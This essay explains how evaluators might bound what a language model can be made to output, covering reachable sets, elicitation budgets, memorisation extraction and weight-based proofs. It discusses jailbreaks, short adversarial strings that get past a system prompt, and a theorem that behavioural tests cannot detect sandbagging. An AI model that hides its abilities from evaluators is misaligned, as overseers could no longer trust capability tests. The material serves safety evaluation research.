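# Bounding what a language model can be made to do under any prompt

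## Why a failed test does not show that a model is incapable

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text, called a prompt, and continues it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that their developers have trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. Evaluators, who may work for the developer, a government or an outside group, try prompts on such a model to find out whether it can do something dangerous, such as breaking into a computer system. If one of the prompts works, they know that it can. If none does, they would like to conclude that no prompt could work, but that is much harder to establish. Bounding a model's behaviour means establishing that no prompt from some stated set makes the model produce outputs of a given kind.

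### From prompt to answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words, single characters or even bytes. For Anthropic's Claude models, a token is about 3.5 English characters, according to the company's *Glossary*. Hugging Face's *Deep dive into Text Generation Inference with LLMs* describes how a model gets from a prompt to an answer. Software splits the prompt into tokens and converts each token into a list of numbers. From these numbers, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A selection rule picks one token, the program adds it to the end of the text, and the computation runs again on the longer text. A 300-word answer takes several hundred rounds.

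The selection rule can be greedy, always taking the most probable token, or it can sample, drawing a token at random according to the computed probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often sampling picks less probable tokens. At a temperature of zero, decoding is greedy and in principle gives one fixed answer to each prompt. In practice, answers from commercial services still vary a little at that setting, and Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* examines why.

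The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training sets. Pretraining sets them by having the model predict the next word across a huge body of text, and fine-tuning adjusts them on further data. The weights usually stay fixed once the model is in public use, so a user who wants different behaviour has to change the text. The user can't change all of it, because a company that builds a product on a model usually puts its own instructions (the system prompt) before the user's words. The context window also limits the text's length. It is all the text the model can draw on at once, including the answer it is writing, and Anthropic's *Context windows* gives its size as one million tokens for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

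### One prompt against all prompts

Hold the weights, the imposed text and the decoding rule fixed, and suppose the rule is greedy. Each permitted prompt now leads to one answer. The reachable set is the collection of all the answers that some permitted prompt leads to. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, took the idea from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how far an operator can steer a system such as an aircraft by its controls. For a language model the prompt is the control. (With sampling, almost any string of tokens has some tiny chance of coming out, so the useful question becomes how large the chance is.)

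An evaluator can show that an output belongs to the reachable set by finding one prompt that produces it. This gives a lower bound on what the model can do. An upper bound requires showing that outputs lie outside the set, which is a claim about every permitted prompt. There are too many prompts to check one at a time. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 prompts of just ten tokens, and a machine that had tried a billion of them every second since the beginning of the universe would have tried fewer than 10^27.

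An upper bound is still possible, because a proof can cover every prompt without testing each one, just as a short argument shows that no even number above two is prime. Bhargava and colleagues searched for prompts to get lower bounds on the reachable set, and proved a theorem about one component of the network to get an upper bound. Their search found that prompts of four tokens or fewer could turn some of the least likely next tokens into the most likely one, so an output that hardly ever appears under ordinary prompts may still be easy to reach.

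A single new prompt can overturn an upper bound that rested on a search, but a lower bound set by a successful prompt still holds if later attempts on the same model under the same conditions fail. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) uses "upper bound" differently, to mean the best performance that anyone can get AI agents to show. In terms of reachability, that is a lower bound, though a high one.

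### Refusing and being unable

An evaluator who claims that "no prompt makes the model do this" may be addressing either of two worries. One is about jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to give what its developer trained it to refuse. In that case the evaluator often knows that the model has the ability and is asking whether the refusal training holds up. The other is about whether the model has the ability at all.

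Suppose an evaluator asks a model for a named person's telephone number, and the model replies that it cannot help with that. The name may be invented and have no number. The person may be real, but the number may have been absent from the training text. Or the model may have learned the number in pretraining, and its developer may have later trained it to withhold private details. The reply is consistent with all three explanations. If the evaluator rewords the request and the model gives the right number, the model evidently had the number and its training to withhold it evidently failed. If fifty rewordings fail to produce the number, all three explanations remain possible, though their probabilities may have changed.

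Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, used requests of this kind, including one that asks how to find a target's phone number. In one version the target was fictional or otherwise unknowable to the model, and in the other it was real and sensitive. Each version had a near-identical partner that the model could properly answer. They measured how the numbers that the network computes on its way to a reply shift between a question that the model answers and one that it declines. The shifts for "don't know" and "won't" pointed in much the same direction. On a scale where 1 means identical, their closest agreement was between 0.70 and 0.79 across six models. Differences between the two kinds of refusal emerged mainly in the later layers of the network.

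So the resemblance goes beyond wording, although looking inside the model helps somewhat to tell the cases apart. The researchers kept only the 213 sets of questions on which all six models refused and answered as intended, which leaves out the unclear cases an evaluator would most want to sort. The signal also reflects the model's reason for refusing, not whether it could have answered, since a model that knows no chemistry can still decline a chemistry question on moral grounds.

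The text of a refusal is an even worse guide to whether a model is capable. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models and classified the reasons given in replies that did not comply. About 70% appealed to ethics, 6% appealed to the model's rules, 23% gave no reason, and only 1% claimed inability. A tester who scores all of these replies as failures on a capability test is mostly recording that the models declined the task. Declining and being unable are easy to confuse because "refusal" often covers both. In *Cannot or Should Not?*, von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) criticized existing classifications for focusing on what a model should not do and neglecting what it cannot do, and they proposed 16 categories that include both kinds.

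*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence from performance using a definition it credits to the philosophers Harding and Sharadin. A system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task when it "tried". The scare quotes are needed because it is unclear what trying amounts to in a program. Under this definition, a model can fail a test and still have the capability, because it may not have "tried" during the test.

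### Failures that belong to the test

Even a model that complies readily can fail a test for reasons that have little to do with its abilities. Every test has a prompt budget, which limits the length of the prompts, the number of attempts, the kind of access, the computing power and the time. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised the limit on computation by giving six models far more tokens than published tests usually allow. On FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, going from one million tokens to ten million raised scores by an average of 11.7 percentage points. On Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert knowledge across many subjects, going from 64,000 tokens to five million raised them by 11.9 points. The gains varied between models, with a spread about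 as large as the average gain.

Other benchmarks hardly moved. HealthBench, a test of clinical reasoning, gained 0.3 points from a budget hundreds of times larger, and it would be natural to conclude that the models had hit their ceiling. Yet when McFadyen and colleagues looked at repeated submissions on the same benchmark, they found that the share of runs above a passing mark rose by about 14 points between the first submission and the best one. The curve was flat in one direction and rising in another. (Counting the best submission flatters the model, since a user would not always know which one to pick. For a claim about what the model can produce, it is the right thing to count.)

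This is a good reason to agree with *Frontier Lag* (2026) that a claim about a model's capabilities is really a claim about a testing configuration if it leaves out how the testers elicited them. Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance through prompting, added tools or further training. *Frontier Lag* also cites work by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, in which differences in elicitation mattered much more on certain tasks than differences between versions of the model.

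### Whether testing can ever give an upper bound

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's capabilities but not upper bounds. Their main reason is that evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited everything a model can do, so they never know how far a result falls short. In their example from computer security, GPT-4 Turbo could exploit 5% of a certain class of software flaws in the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. Researchers on Google's Project Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, meaning software that provides a model with tools and a way of working. It exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt and all of them with several attempts.

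Language models can learn skills from material in the prompt, an ability researchers call in-context learning. A model that narrowly fails at each component of a dangerous task might therefore complete the whole task when given the right examples, and evaluators would get no clear warning of this from the component scores.

The security example shows a little less about prompts alone, because the improvement came from changing the model's surroundings. Barnett and Thiergart also count further training among the things that could raise performance. A limit on what a fixed model does under a stated set of prompts is a narrower claim than a limit on everything anyone could build from it, so it might hold even where the broader limit fails. Their argument also concerns current evaluations, which rely on observing behaviour, and a mathematical proof from the weights would be a different kind of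 evidence.

Later work on behavioural testing has strengthened this argument. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, calls it a commonplace that tests can show an ability but not its absence, and then proves a version of this claim. A model that can tell apart every pair of inputs its evaluator can, and others too, can always treat some inputs as identical and answer as a less discerning model would. A model that cannot tell two inputs apart has to treat them alike, so it cannot imitate a model that can. Testing can therefore expose a model that pretends to make distinctions it cannot make, but it cannot detect one that hides distinctions it can make. Mahran concludes that without the model's cooperation, behaviour alone cannot show that it lacks an ability. The theorem assumes that the model has whatever computation the imitation requires, and it covers only the ability to tell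 inputs apart, which is necessary for a skill but not sufficient. It shows that behavioural tests could not detect perfect sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test), but it does not show how often real models sandbag.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper bound on a model's score on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. It reasons that if the testers are more skilled and better resourced than the model's users, and the deployment does not change, the users will not get anything out of the model that the testers could not. Redwood Research does not treat this as guaranteed, and calls how well elicitation works "a messy empirical question".

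The two positions are closer than they sound. Barnett and Thiergart make an exception for misuse, where the evaluator need only consider what human attackers could elicit. They accept that evaluators could in principle determine this if they outdid every attacker, for instance by testing versions of the model without safety training or by fine-tuning it for the dangerous task. They doubt that anyone does so at present, and if the weights leak, the attackers have the same advantages. They do not accept that the exception extends to a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no human tester found.

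Whether failed tests can support an upper bound depends largely on how certain the bound has to be. A strict guarantee would be something like a theorem that the model will not do a given thing, whatever elicitation techniques people invent in future. Testing prompts cannot prove this, but it can inform a probabilistic prediction. An evaluator who has spent a million dollars on elicitation might estimate what ten or a hundred times as much would achieve, state a range, and treat the model as dangerous if the top of the range crosses a threshold agreed beforehand. On this view, a failed test is weak evidence that the model is incapable, and the evidence grows stronger with the effort put into the test. Evaluators can also check old predictions against what users later managed and widen the next range accordingly.

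The sceptic can answer that there is still no accepted measure of elicitation effort, so the range may owe more to expert guesswork than to statistics. The forecaster can reply that researchers could collect the missing data by running the same models at many levels of elicitation and checking whether performance follows a curve steady enough to extend. Such a curve would have to predict jumps as large as one from 5% to 71% after a change of scaffolding. If performance does not follow a steady curve, that is a reason for more caution.

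## Stating exactly what is to be ruled out

An evaluator who hopes to prove or forecast a limit has to state it definitely enough that some observation could refute it. "The model cannot reveal a certain doctor's private telephone number" is too vague, because someone could type the number into the prompt and ask the model to repeat it, or ask for random ten-digit numbers tens of billions of times. The number would probably come out either way, even though the model had revealed nothing. So the evaluator has to decide what counts as the number coming out, what people may put into the model, how probable the output has to be, and how much effort the prompter may use.

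### The behaviour and the test that recognises it

In control theory, a readout map is the function that turns a system's state into the measurement an observer takes of it. Bhargava and colleagues take the state to be the whole text so far. Their readout map returns the last r tokens, so an output counts as reached only if it matches token for token. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) allows any measurement that a fixed rule can compute from the model's answer, such as its length in characters or whether it is classified as toxic. If the measurement is a score on a continuous scale, it only has to fall within a user-set margin of the target.

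For the doctor's phone number, the test might look for the ten digits in order. It would miss an answer that spells the digits as words or gives them backwards. An evaluator could then truthfully report that no prompt had produced a match, even if anyone reading the transcripts could work out the number. A narrow test makes a claim easier to establish but less useful. The evaluator could ask a second language model to judge whether an answer gives the number away. This would catch more of these cases, but the claim would then be about which outputs the judge flags, and the judge can make mistakes.

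The choice of what to rule out can change the result a good deal. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) studied how much of *The Da Vinci Code* can be extracted from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, by prompting it with the preceding passage of the book. They counted text that would appear with at least 95% probability within 100,000 samples. This covered 12.3% of the book when every token had to match, and at least 18.7% when up to five token edits were allowed in a 50-token passage.

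In *Taming AI Bots*, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) define a meaning as a set of sentences that a classifier treats as equivalent, even if they share no words. This is closer than exact wording to what an evaluator usually cares about. But someone has to supply the classifier, and Soatto and colleagues concede that two human annotators may give the same sentence contrary meanings.

### The permitted inputs

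Most claims about prompts concern text. But someone who has the weights can also give the model a soft prompt, which uses freely chosen vectors instead of the vectors that stand for words. A limit on what text prompts can do therefore may not hold for soft prompts.

The prompt can come before the imposed text or after it. Bhargava and colleagues concentrate on prompts that come before, which suits a company writing a system prompt. For a chatbot's user, the system prompt is part of the imposed text, and the user's prompt comes after it. Language models usually process each token using only that token and earlier ones, so only a prompt that comes first can alter how the network processes the imposed text. A limit for one arrangement therefore may not hold for the other. Their definition also lets the prompter insert tokens while the model is writing, which developers building on a model can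 generally do but users of a finished product often can't.

Whether a system prompt stops a model from giving a particular output can depend on whether the user can add a few tokens to the request. In *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024) found two tokens that, when added to a fixed request for a famous quotation, made Llama-2-7B-chat produce one particular quotation. They then added a system prompt telling the model not to give famous quotations. The model declined the plain request, but a new short string of odd tokens still made it produce the same quotation.

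Conversations and tools further widen the range of possible inputs. Cheng and colleagues define a reachable set for each turn of a dialogue, which contains every measurement that some sequence of user inputs can lead to by that turn. The user can read each answer before writing the next input, so limiting the length of each message does little unless the number of messages is also limited. If the model can open web pages, a prompt of ten tokens can point to a page of any length. If the prompter also controls that page, its text is effectively part of the prompt.

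### The reachable set in symbols

Write x₀ for the imposed text, u for the prompt, |u| for its length in tokens, and y for an output. Assume greedy decoding. Bhargava and colleagues' reachable output set for prompts of at most k tokens is then:

R^k(x₀) = { y : some prompt u with |u| ≤ k makes the model produce y, given x₀ }

The reachable set contains every output that a prompter can get from the model with k tokens or fewer, when x₀ is the part of the input that the prompter cannot change. Without the limit on length, the set is written R(x₀). A model is output controllable if R(x₀) contains every possible string of tokens, whatever x₀ is. Learning that a model is not output controllable should not reassure an evaluator, because a single unreachable string of nonsense is enough to make a model uncontrollable.

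Nobody can check every string, so Bhargava and colleagues also give a statistical version. Take a dataset of pairs, each consisting of an imposed text x₀ and a desired output y. The model is k-ε controllable on that dataset if, for a pair drawn at random,

Pr{ y ∉ R^k(x₀) } ≤ ε

A model is k-ε controllable if, for a random pair of starting text and desired output, the chance that no prompt of up to k tokens produces that output is at most ε. If prompts of up to ten tokens can produce the desired output for 97% of pairs, which is roughly what the reported searches achieved for the next token of Wikipedia passages, the model is k-ε controllable with k = 10 and ε = 0.03.

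This is a good measure of how steerable a model is, but an evaluator who wants to rule out a behaviour needs a different statement. Let T be the target behaviour, the set of outputs treated as dangerous in the test. The evaluator wants R^k(x₀) and T to share no outputs for every imposed text x₀ the developer might use. An average over a dataset can't establish this, because a model might resist 99% of the pairs and still produce an output in T.

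### How probable an output has to be

Greedy decoding keeps the definitions simple, but most products sample, so almost every output has some chance of appearing. Soatto and colleagues keep only the sentences whose probability is at least a threshold θ. They call a model controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some starting point leads to it with probability close to 1 in a limited number of steps.

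A threshold near 1 suits an engineer who wants dependable control. For ruling out danger it is far too high, since an output with a 30% chance would fail to count as reachable and any user could get it in a few attempts. The threshold also has to apply to the target behaviour as a whole. A set of dangerous instructions may have millions of wordings, each with a tiny probability, that together make up most of what the model would answer. The claim for a model that samples is then:

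the largest value of P(T | u, x₀), over all permitted prompts u, is at most θ

Here P(T | u, x₀) is the elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer to the prompt u shows the target behaviour.

The right θ depends on how many attempts the prompt budget allows. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, then n independent attempts succeed at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. If every permitted prompt has a success probability below θ, the chance of any success in n attempts is at most nθ, even if the prompter changes the prompt after each failure. An evaluator who wants to keep this chance below 1% over 100,000 attempts needs a θ of one in ten million.

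At the other extreme, Cooper and colleagues consider a passage with a probability of 10^-21. Getting it with 95% probability would take about 3 × 10^21 attempts, which at a thousand a second is nearly seven times the age of the universe. It makes sense to call such a passage out of reach for someone who can only sample. But Cooper and colleagues also mention a different way of decoding that recovers low-probability passages for about the cost of 20 samples. The kind of access in the prompt budget matters here as much as the number of attempts, because someone who holds the weights can choose the decoding rule. (The rule can also help the defender. When a system samples only from the 40 most probable tokens at each step, an output that needs any other token has a probability of exactly zero for that prompt, though another prompt might move the token into the top 40.)

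The budget should also limit time, for a similar reason. A model that keeps generating at random would eventually reach every state, so Soatto and colleagues suggest a shorter time horizon, for instance a prompt engineer's working day. Whether someone can steer the model to a particular meaning is a real question only under such a limit.

A threshold can also apply to an outcome's probability across many prompts rather than under the best one. Cheng and colleagues draw prompts at random from a stated distribution and discard any outcome whose probability across those draws is below p. Suppose one prompt in a million makes the model give the doctor's number every time. The elicitation probability for that prompt is 1, but the outcome's probability across prompts is one in a million, so setting p at one in a thousand would remove it from the reachable set. This threshold is reasonable for describing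 what ordinary users will run into, but it's a poor guide to what a determined attacker can find.

### A prompt that contains its own answer

The definitions above still allow the prompter to paste in the answer and ask the model to repeat it. Bhargava and colleagues exclude cases where the prompter writes the desired output in the model's place, but that doesn't exclude requests to repeat text, because the model generates those tokens itself. Cooper and colleagues tried such requests on OLMo 2 32B Instruct, an open model whose training data is public. The model exactly repeated 70.1% of 3,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 70.6% of 3,000 that postdated it. Nearly any short passage can be reached this way, and reaching it shows only that the model can copy. A useful claim therefore has to take into account how much information the prompt supplies.

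The simplest way to account for what the prompt supplies is to measure its length. Schwarzschild and colleagues divide the number of tokens in the target by the number in the shortest prompt that produces it under greedy decoding. If this ratio is above 1 for a passage of training text, they count the passage as memorised, since some of it must have come from the weights. A prompt that quotes the whole target can't have a ratio above 1. *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) relates the measure to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string.

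However, counting tokens understates how much information a strange prompt can carry. With a vocabulary of 30,000, a freely chosen token can carry almost 15 bits, while a word in an ordinary sentence carries much less because the words before it make it partly predictable. A gibberish prompt can therefore encode a sentence slightly longer than itself. Using a slightly looser test of success, Cooper and colleagues got Llama 2 13B to produce a 17-token quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky with a 14-token prompt, and a 23-token remark by the basketball player Jalen Brunson with a 22-token prompt. Brunson made the remark in 2026, long after the model was trained, so the model cannot have memorised it. The prompt reused several words from the remark.

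Cooper and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for words that the prompt shares with the target, though they have not validated one. Schwarzschild and colleagues had already allowed for a stricter threshold than 1, such as the compression achieved on the same text by another language model that was not trained on it. That seems the better fix, because it compares the prompt with how much information the target contains. It would also help with a case that Schwarzschild and colleagues leave unresolved, in which the short prompt "count from 1 to 1000" produces thousands of tokens that contain very little information.

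Comparing the lengths of the prompt and the answer doesn't help with the doctor's number, because ten digits hold only about 33 bits and any natural question that names the doctor is longer. The evaluator can instead forbid prompts that contain the digits, or compare the result with guessing. Someone who supplies seven digits and asks for the other three would succeed by luck once in a thousand attempts, so only a higher rate suggests that the number is stored in the model.

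Cooper and colleagues base their method on a comparison of this kind. They run the same procedure on matched text that the model cannot have seen, and count only the excess over that baseline. Given 50 tokens of a Wikipedia article from its training data, the base version of OLMo 2 32B produced the next ten tokens exactly in 7.54% of cases. For articles written after its training, the rate was 1.84%, so ordinary predictability accounts for about a quarter of the first figure. The comparison also controls for copying, because asking the model to repeat text raises both rates equally. However, it depends on finding a good match, and no exact match exists for an author who will never write again.

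Skills are harder to separate from the prompt than facts are. An expert might break a problem into steps so small that the model only fills in trivial gaps, even though no part of the answer appears in the prompt. The natural baseline is what the same person achieves without the model, and researchers call the difference uplift. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) measured uplift across eight sets of problems relevant to biological security, giving participants up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to 2025 language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

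The models working alone often did better than the novices who used them. So the measured uplift depends on the prompter's skill as well as the model, and a small uplift for novices would not rule out a large one for people who prompt better. It also depends on the test. These tasks were all done on a computer, whereas *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial of five laboratory tasks. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet with language models.

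The definition also needs a baseline against which to measure a model's help. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes a version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which sets out when the company requires stronger safeguards. In that version, a model reaches the "High" level for biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating known threats, compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. If the baseline were today's tools, which include other companies' models, a very capable new model could add almost nothing.

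The same problem arises when the tester trains the model, since training examples can carry the answers just as a prompt can. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) measures in bits how much predictive information a model absorbs from its training examples. It adds up how much worse the model predicts each training label when it first sees it than the finished model predicts labels for unseen examples. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) instead rewards answers at random, so that the rewards carry no information about which answers are correct.

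With these choices made, the claim about the doctor's number might read: "When this version of the model runs with this system prompt and no tools, no single text prompt of up to 2,000 tokens that omits the number's digits makes it output the number, in figures or words, with probability above one in ten million." This claim is much narrower than the original, but a single prompt could refute it.

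### What counting alone can rule out

One upper bound on the number of reachable outputs holds for any weights and any fixed imposed text. Under greedy decoding, each prompt leads to one output, so the model can't have more reachable outputs than there are prompts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 prompts of up to ten tokens and about 10^470 possible outputs of 100 tokens. These prompts can therefore reach at most about one in 10^423 of those outputs.

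A weaker form of the bound holds under sampling. The probabilities of all the 100-token outputs to a given prompt add up to at most 1, so no more than 1/θ of them can have a probability of θ or higher. If θ is one in ten million, each prompt has at most ten million such outputs, and all the ten-token prompts together have at most about 10^54, a tiny fraction of the 10^470 possible 100-token outputs.

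But the bound does not identify any particular output that no ten-token prompt can produce. Almost all of the 10^470 strings are gibberish that nobody would want to rule out. Training concentrates a model's probability on the tiny share that reads like human writing, which includes the dangerous outputs. If the target behaviour consisted of a billion differently worded recipes for a poison, 10^47 prompts would be more than enough for each recipe to have its own. Counting also can't rule out that each of the 10^10 ten-digit telephone numbers has a ten-token prompt that produces it.

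The bound also weakens quickly as prompts lengthen. Every extra token multiplies the number of prompts by 50,000. At 100 tokens, a short paragraph, there are as many prompts as outputs, so the bound excludes nothing. Ten messages of ten tokens each have the same effect. So does a soft prompt with a single free vector, because in a model that represents each token by 4,096 16-bit numbers, that vector has 2^65,536 possible settings, or more than 10^19,000.

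A proof that excludes the doctor's number in particular would have to use facts about the weights. Bhargava and colleagues use such facts in their theorem about self-attention, the component through which tokens exchange information.

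## Proving from the weights that an output is out of reach

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which represent each token as a list of numbers, called a vector, and pass it through a stack of layers. Self-attention is the only operation in a layer that doesn't handle each token separately, so a prompt can change what the model does with the imposed text only through self-attention. Self-attention is therefore a natural place to look for a limit on the prompt's influence.

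### A limit on one attention layer

A self-attention layer multiplies each token's vector by three matrices of trained weights to get a query, a key and a value. For tokens A and B, the layer combines A's query with B's key into a single number, the attention logit, and raises e to that number to get the raw weight of B's value in the output for A. That output is the weighted average of all the tokens' values, using these weights.

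Such an average splits into a part that comes from the imposed tokens and a part that comes from the prompt. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether any prompt can make the layer output a target vector y* at the position of imposed token i. Without a prompt, the layer outputs some vector there, and part of it usually lies at right angles to y*. Call the length of that part the misaligned component, c_i. To hit the target, the prompt's part of the average has to cancel the misalignment completely. Bhargava and colleagues prove that no prompt of k vectors can do this if

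c_i > k γ_i, where γ_i = (e^α / g_i) σ_v M_u and α = σ_q σ_key M_u M_x / √d_key

The symbols have the following meanings:

- M_u is the length of the longest vector in the prompt, and M_x is the length of the longest imposed vector.
- σ_q, σ_key and σ_v are the largest singular values of the query, key and value matrices. A matrix's largest singular value is the most that it can stretch any vector.
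- d_key is the number of entries in a key. Attention layers divide their logits by its square root to keep them moderate.
- α is a ceiling on the attention logit between an imposed token and a prompt token, so e^α is the most raw weight that a prompt token can get.
- g_i is the total raw weight that token i gives to the imposed text, including itself.

For example, suppose d_key and every length and singular value are 1. Then α is 1. If there are ten imposed tokens and their attention logits are all zero, each has a raw weight of 1, so g_i is 10 and γ_i is 2.72/10, or about 0.27. A misaligned component of 0.5 is then too large for one prompt vector to correct. That vector can take at most 2.72 of a total raw weight of 12.72, so it adds a vector of length at most 0.21, while the misaligned component shrinks only from 0.5 to 0.39. At least 0.18 remains, which rules out the target and everything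 within 0.18 of it. With two prompt vectors, kγ_i is 0.54 and the theorem no longer excludes the target, though two vectors may still be unable to reach it.

The exponential can make the theorem's bound too loose to be useful. If the query matrix can stretch vectors tenfold, α is 10 and γ_i is about 2,200. The output in this example is an average of values with length at most 1, so its misaligned component cannot exceed 1, and the theorem excludes nothing even for a single prompt vector.

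Prompt length also limits what the theorem can exclude, whatever the model's weights. If the prompt's vectors may be as long as the imposed ones, no imposed token can have a raw weight above e^α. With m imposed tokens, g_i is then at most m times e^α, so kγ_i is at least (k/m)σ_v M_u. Once k reaches m, kγ_i is at least as large as the misaligned component can ever be. The theorem can therefore exclude outputs only for prompts shorter than the imposed text, so it excludes nothing when a chatbot's user writes more than the system prompt contains, as users often can.

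### From one layer to a whole model

The theorem treats the imposed vectors as fixed, which is true only in the first layer. By the second layer, the imposed tokens' vectors depend on the prompt, so an evaluator cannot simply apply the theorem again. Real layers also add their input back to their output (the residual stream) and pass the result through further nonlinear steps. Bhargava and colleagues list extending the theorem to such layers as an open problem. The theorem also covers only the layer's output at the imposed positions. If the user's text comes last, the output at that text's positions matters too.

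Even for a single layer, the theorem excludes only a vector and its close neighbours. An evaluator wants to rule out text, and many different final vectors can lead to the same next token. A proof that the model can't output the doctor's telephone number would have to show that, at some position in the number, no permitted prompt makes the model produce the correct digit. It would therefore have to exclude every final vector that makes that digit the top choice.

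In *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs*, Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron (2025) prove limits on the next token of a complete one-layer model. They call a model "overwhelmed" by a fixed text if adding any other text of up to a set length, followed by a fixed final token, leaves the next token unchanged. Under greedy decoding, the reachable set for that token then contains only one token. Their algorithm measures the gap between the top two token scores on a sample input and computes an upper bound on how much any score can change when the added text changes. If the bound is less than half the gap, no added text can change which token scores highest.

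Stambler and colleagues trained a one-layer model on news articles and allowed only reorderings of a given passage, such as 24 words from *Hamlet*, which makes the upper bound much tighter. They used fixed texts of up to 500 tokens, some of which just repeated "what is it", and the algorithm proved that the fixed text overwhelmed the model in some cases. The bound barely changed until the fixed text reached about 180 tokens. This is a real upper bound on a trained model, but it is much easier to show that the order of 24 words makes no difference than to show the same for arbitrary text. Overwhelming a model can also be unsafe, since a user's text that does so could make the model ignore part of the system prompt.

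Stambler and colleagues say that their method extends to deeper models, but with bounds too loose to be useful. Such extensions rely on Lipschitz constants. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can magnify the difference between two inputs. If each of two layers can magnify a difference tenfold, a proof has to allow for a factor of 100, even if no real input produces the worst case in both layers.

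In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with 145 million weights while enforcing a ceiling on the Lipschitz constant. With a ceiling below 10, the model predicted 21% of next tokens correctly on internet text. To match the 39.4% of an ordinary model, they had to raise the ceiling to 10^264. The largest activation in that model was only 160 on a sample of 393,000 tokens, so it was far from the worst case on that sample. A proof can't rely on this observation, because an untried prompt might produce much larger activations.

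*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) argues against trading model accuracy for a stronger proof, because a low Lipschitz constant prevents attention from focusing sharply on some tokens and ignoring others, and the resulting certificates are still weak.

### How many answers a prompt can install

Lipschitz constants can also bound how much a model learns from a prompt. Given k inputs and a chosen output for each, a prompt memorises these pairs if placing it before each input makes the transformer give the corresponding output, to within an error ε. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2025) proves that the number of pairs a prompt can reliably memorise grows at most linearly with the prompt's length. The result covers soft prompts and therefore text prompts.

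The proof compares two counts. Let L be the transformer's Lipschitz constant, d the number of entries in a vector and r the greatest length a vector may have. Two soft prompts that are close enough together produce outputs that differ by less than ε. So although there are infinitely many soft prompts of p vectors, they fall into at most about (3Lr/ε)^(dp) groups with practically the same effects. If each output consists of m vectors, there are at least (r/3ε)^(dmk) clearly different lists of k outputs. One group of prompts can produce only one of these lists. The lists outnumber the groups once

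k > (p/m) × log(3Lr/ε) / log(r/3ε)

Beyond that point, the share of lists that some prompt can produce falls exponentially as k grows. This follows from the same counting bound, which applies to soft prompts because the Lipschitz constant makes them countable.

Suppose the error is a thirtieth of r and each output is a single vector. Each prompt vector can then install about five outputs if the Lipschitz constant L is 1,000, and about 266 if L is 10^264. (The 10^264 figure is from Newhouse and colleagues, who measure vectors differently, so it indicates only the scale.) The number of outputs grows with the logarithm of L, so even an enormous Lipschitz constant weakens the bound only to a limited extent.

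A further theorem by Meyer and colleagues gives a ceiling on k that holds for prompts of any length. Because attention takes averages, a long prompt's effect depends on how its vectors are distributed, and only finitely many distributions can be told apart at any given precision. The ceiling is roughly (2Lr)^d, times a logarithmic factor, where L is the Lipschitz constant. For BERT-base, an early language model from Google, d is 768 and r, the maximum vector length, is about 30. Even if L were only 1, the ceiling would be above 10^1,365. With L at 10^264, it would have more than 200,000 digits. At that L, the proportional limit allows a prompt of a million tokens to install fewer than 300 million single-vector outputs.

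Meyer and colleagues present the ceiling as a formal explanation of why models get worse at using very long prompts. The ceiling is so high that this explanation is hard to accept, although a model's true capacity may be far below it.

Even a tight limit on memorised input-output pairs would not rule out any one dangerous act, because a single harmful answer is only one pair. A jailbreak also doesn't need to contain the answers it elicits, just as the instruction "translate into French" determines the right output for endlessly many inputs because the ability to translate is already in the weights. And the theorems limit only the share of possible lists that prompts can produce, without identifying any particular list that is out of reach.

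For a transformer with a single layer, Meyer and colleagues prove a stronger result, extending 2023 work by Wang and others. When two inputs end in the same token and differ in the token before it, the prompt adds the same vector and the same raw weight to both attention averages. With one set of query, key and value matrices and d at 768, the prompter therefore controls 769 numbers, while the two outputs contain 1,536. Given a mild condition on the size of the layer's other weights, most pairs of outputs are out of reach however long the prompt is. The argument fails with a second layer because the final token enters that layer with a different vector in each input, so its queries differ and the prompt can contribute something different to each.

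### Tokens that no prompt can put first

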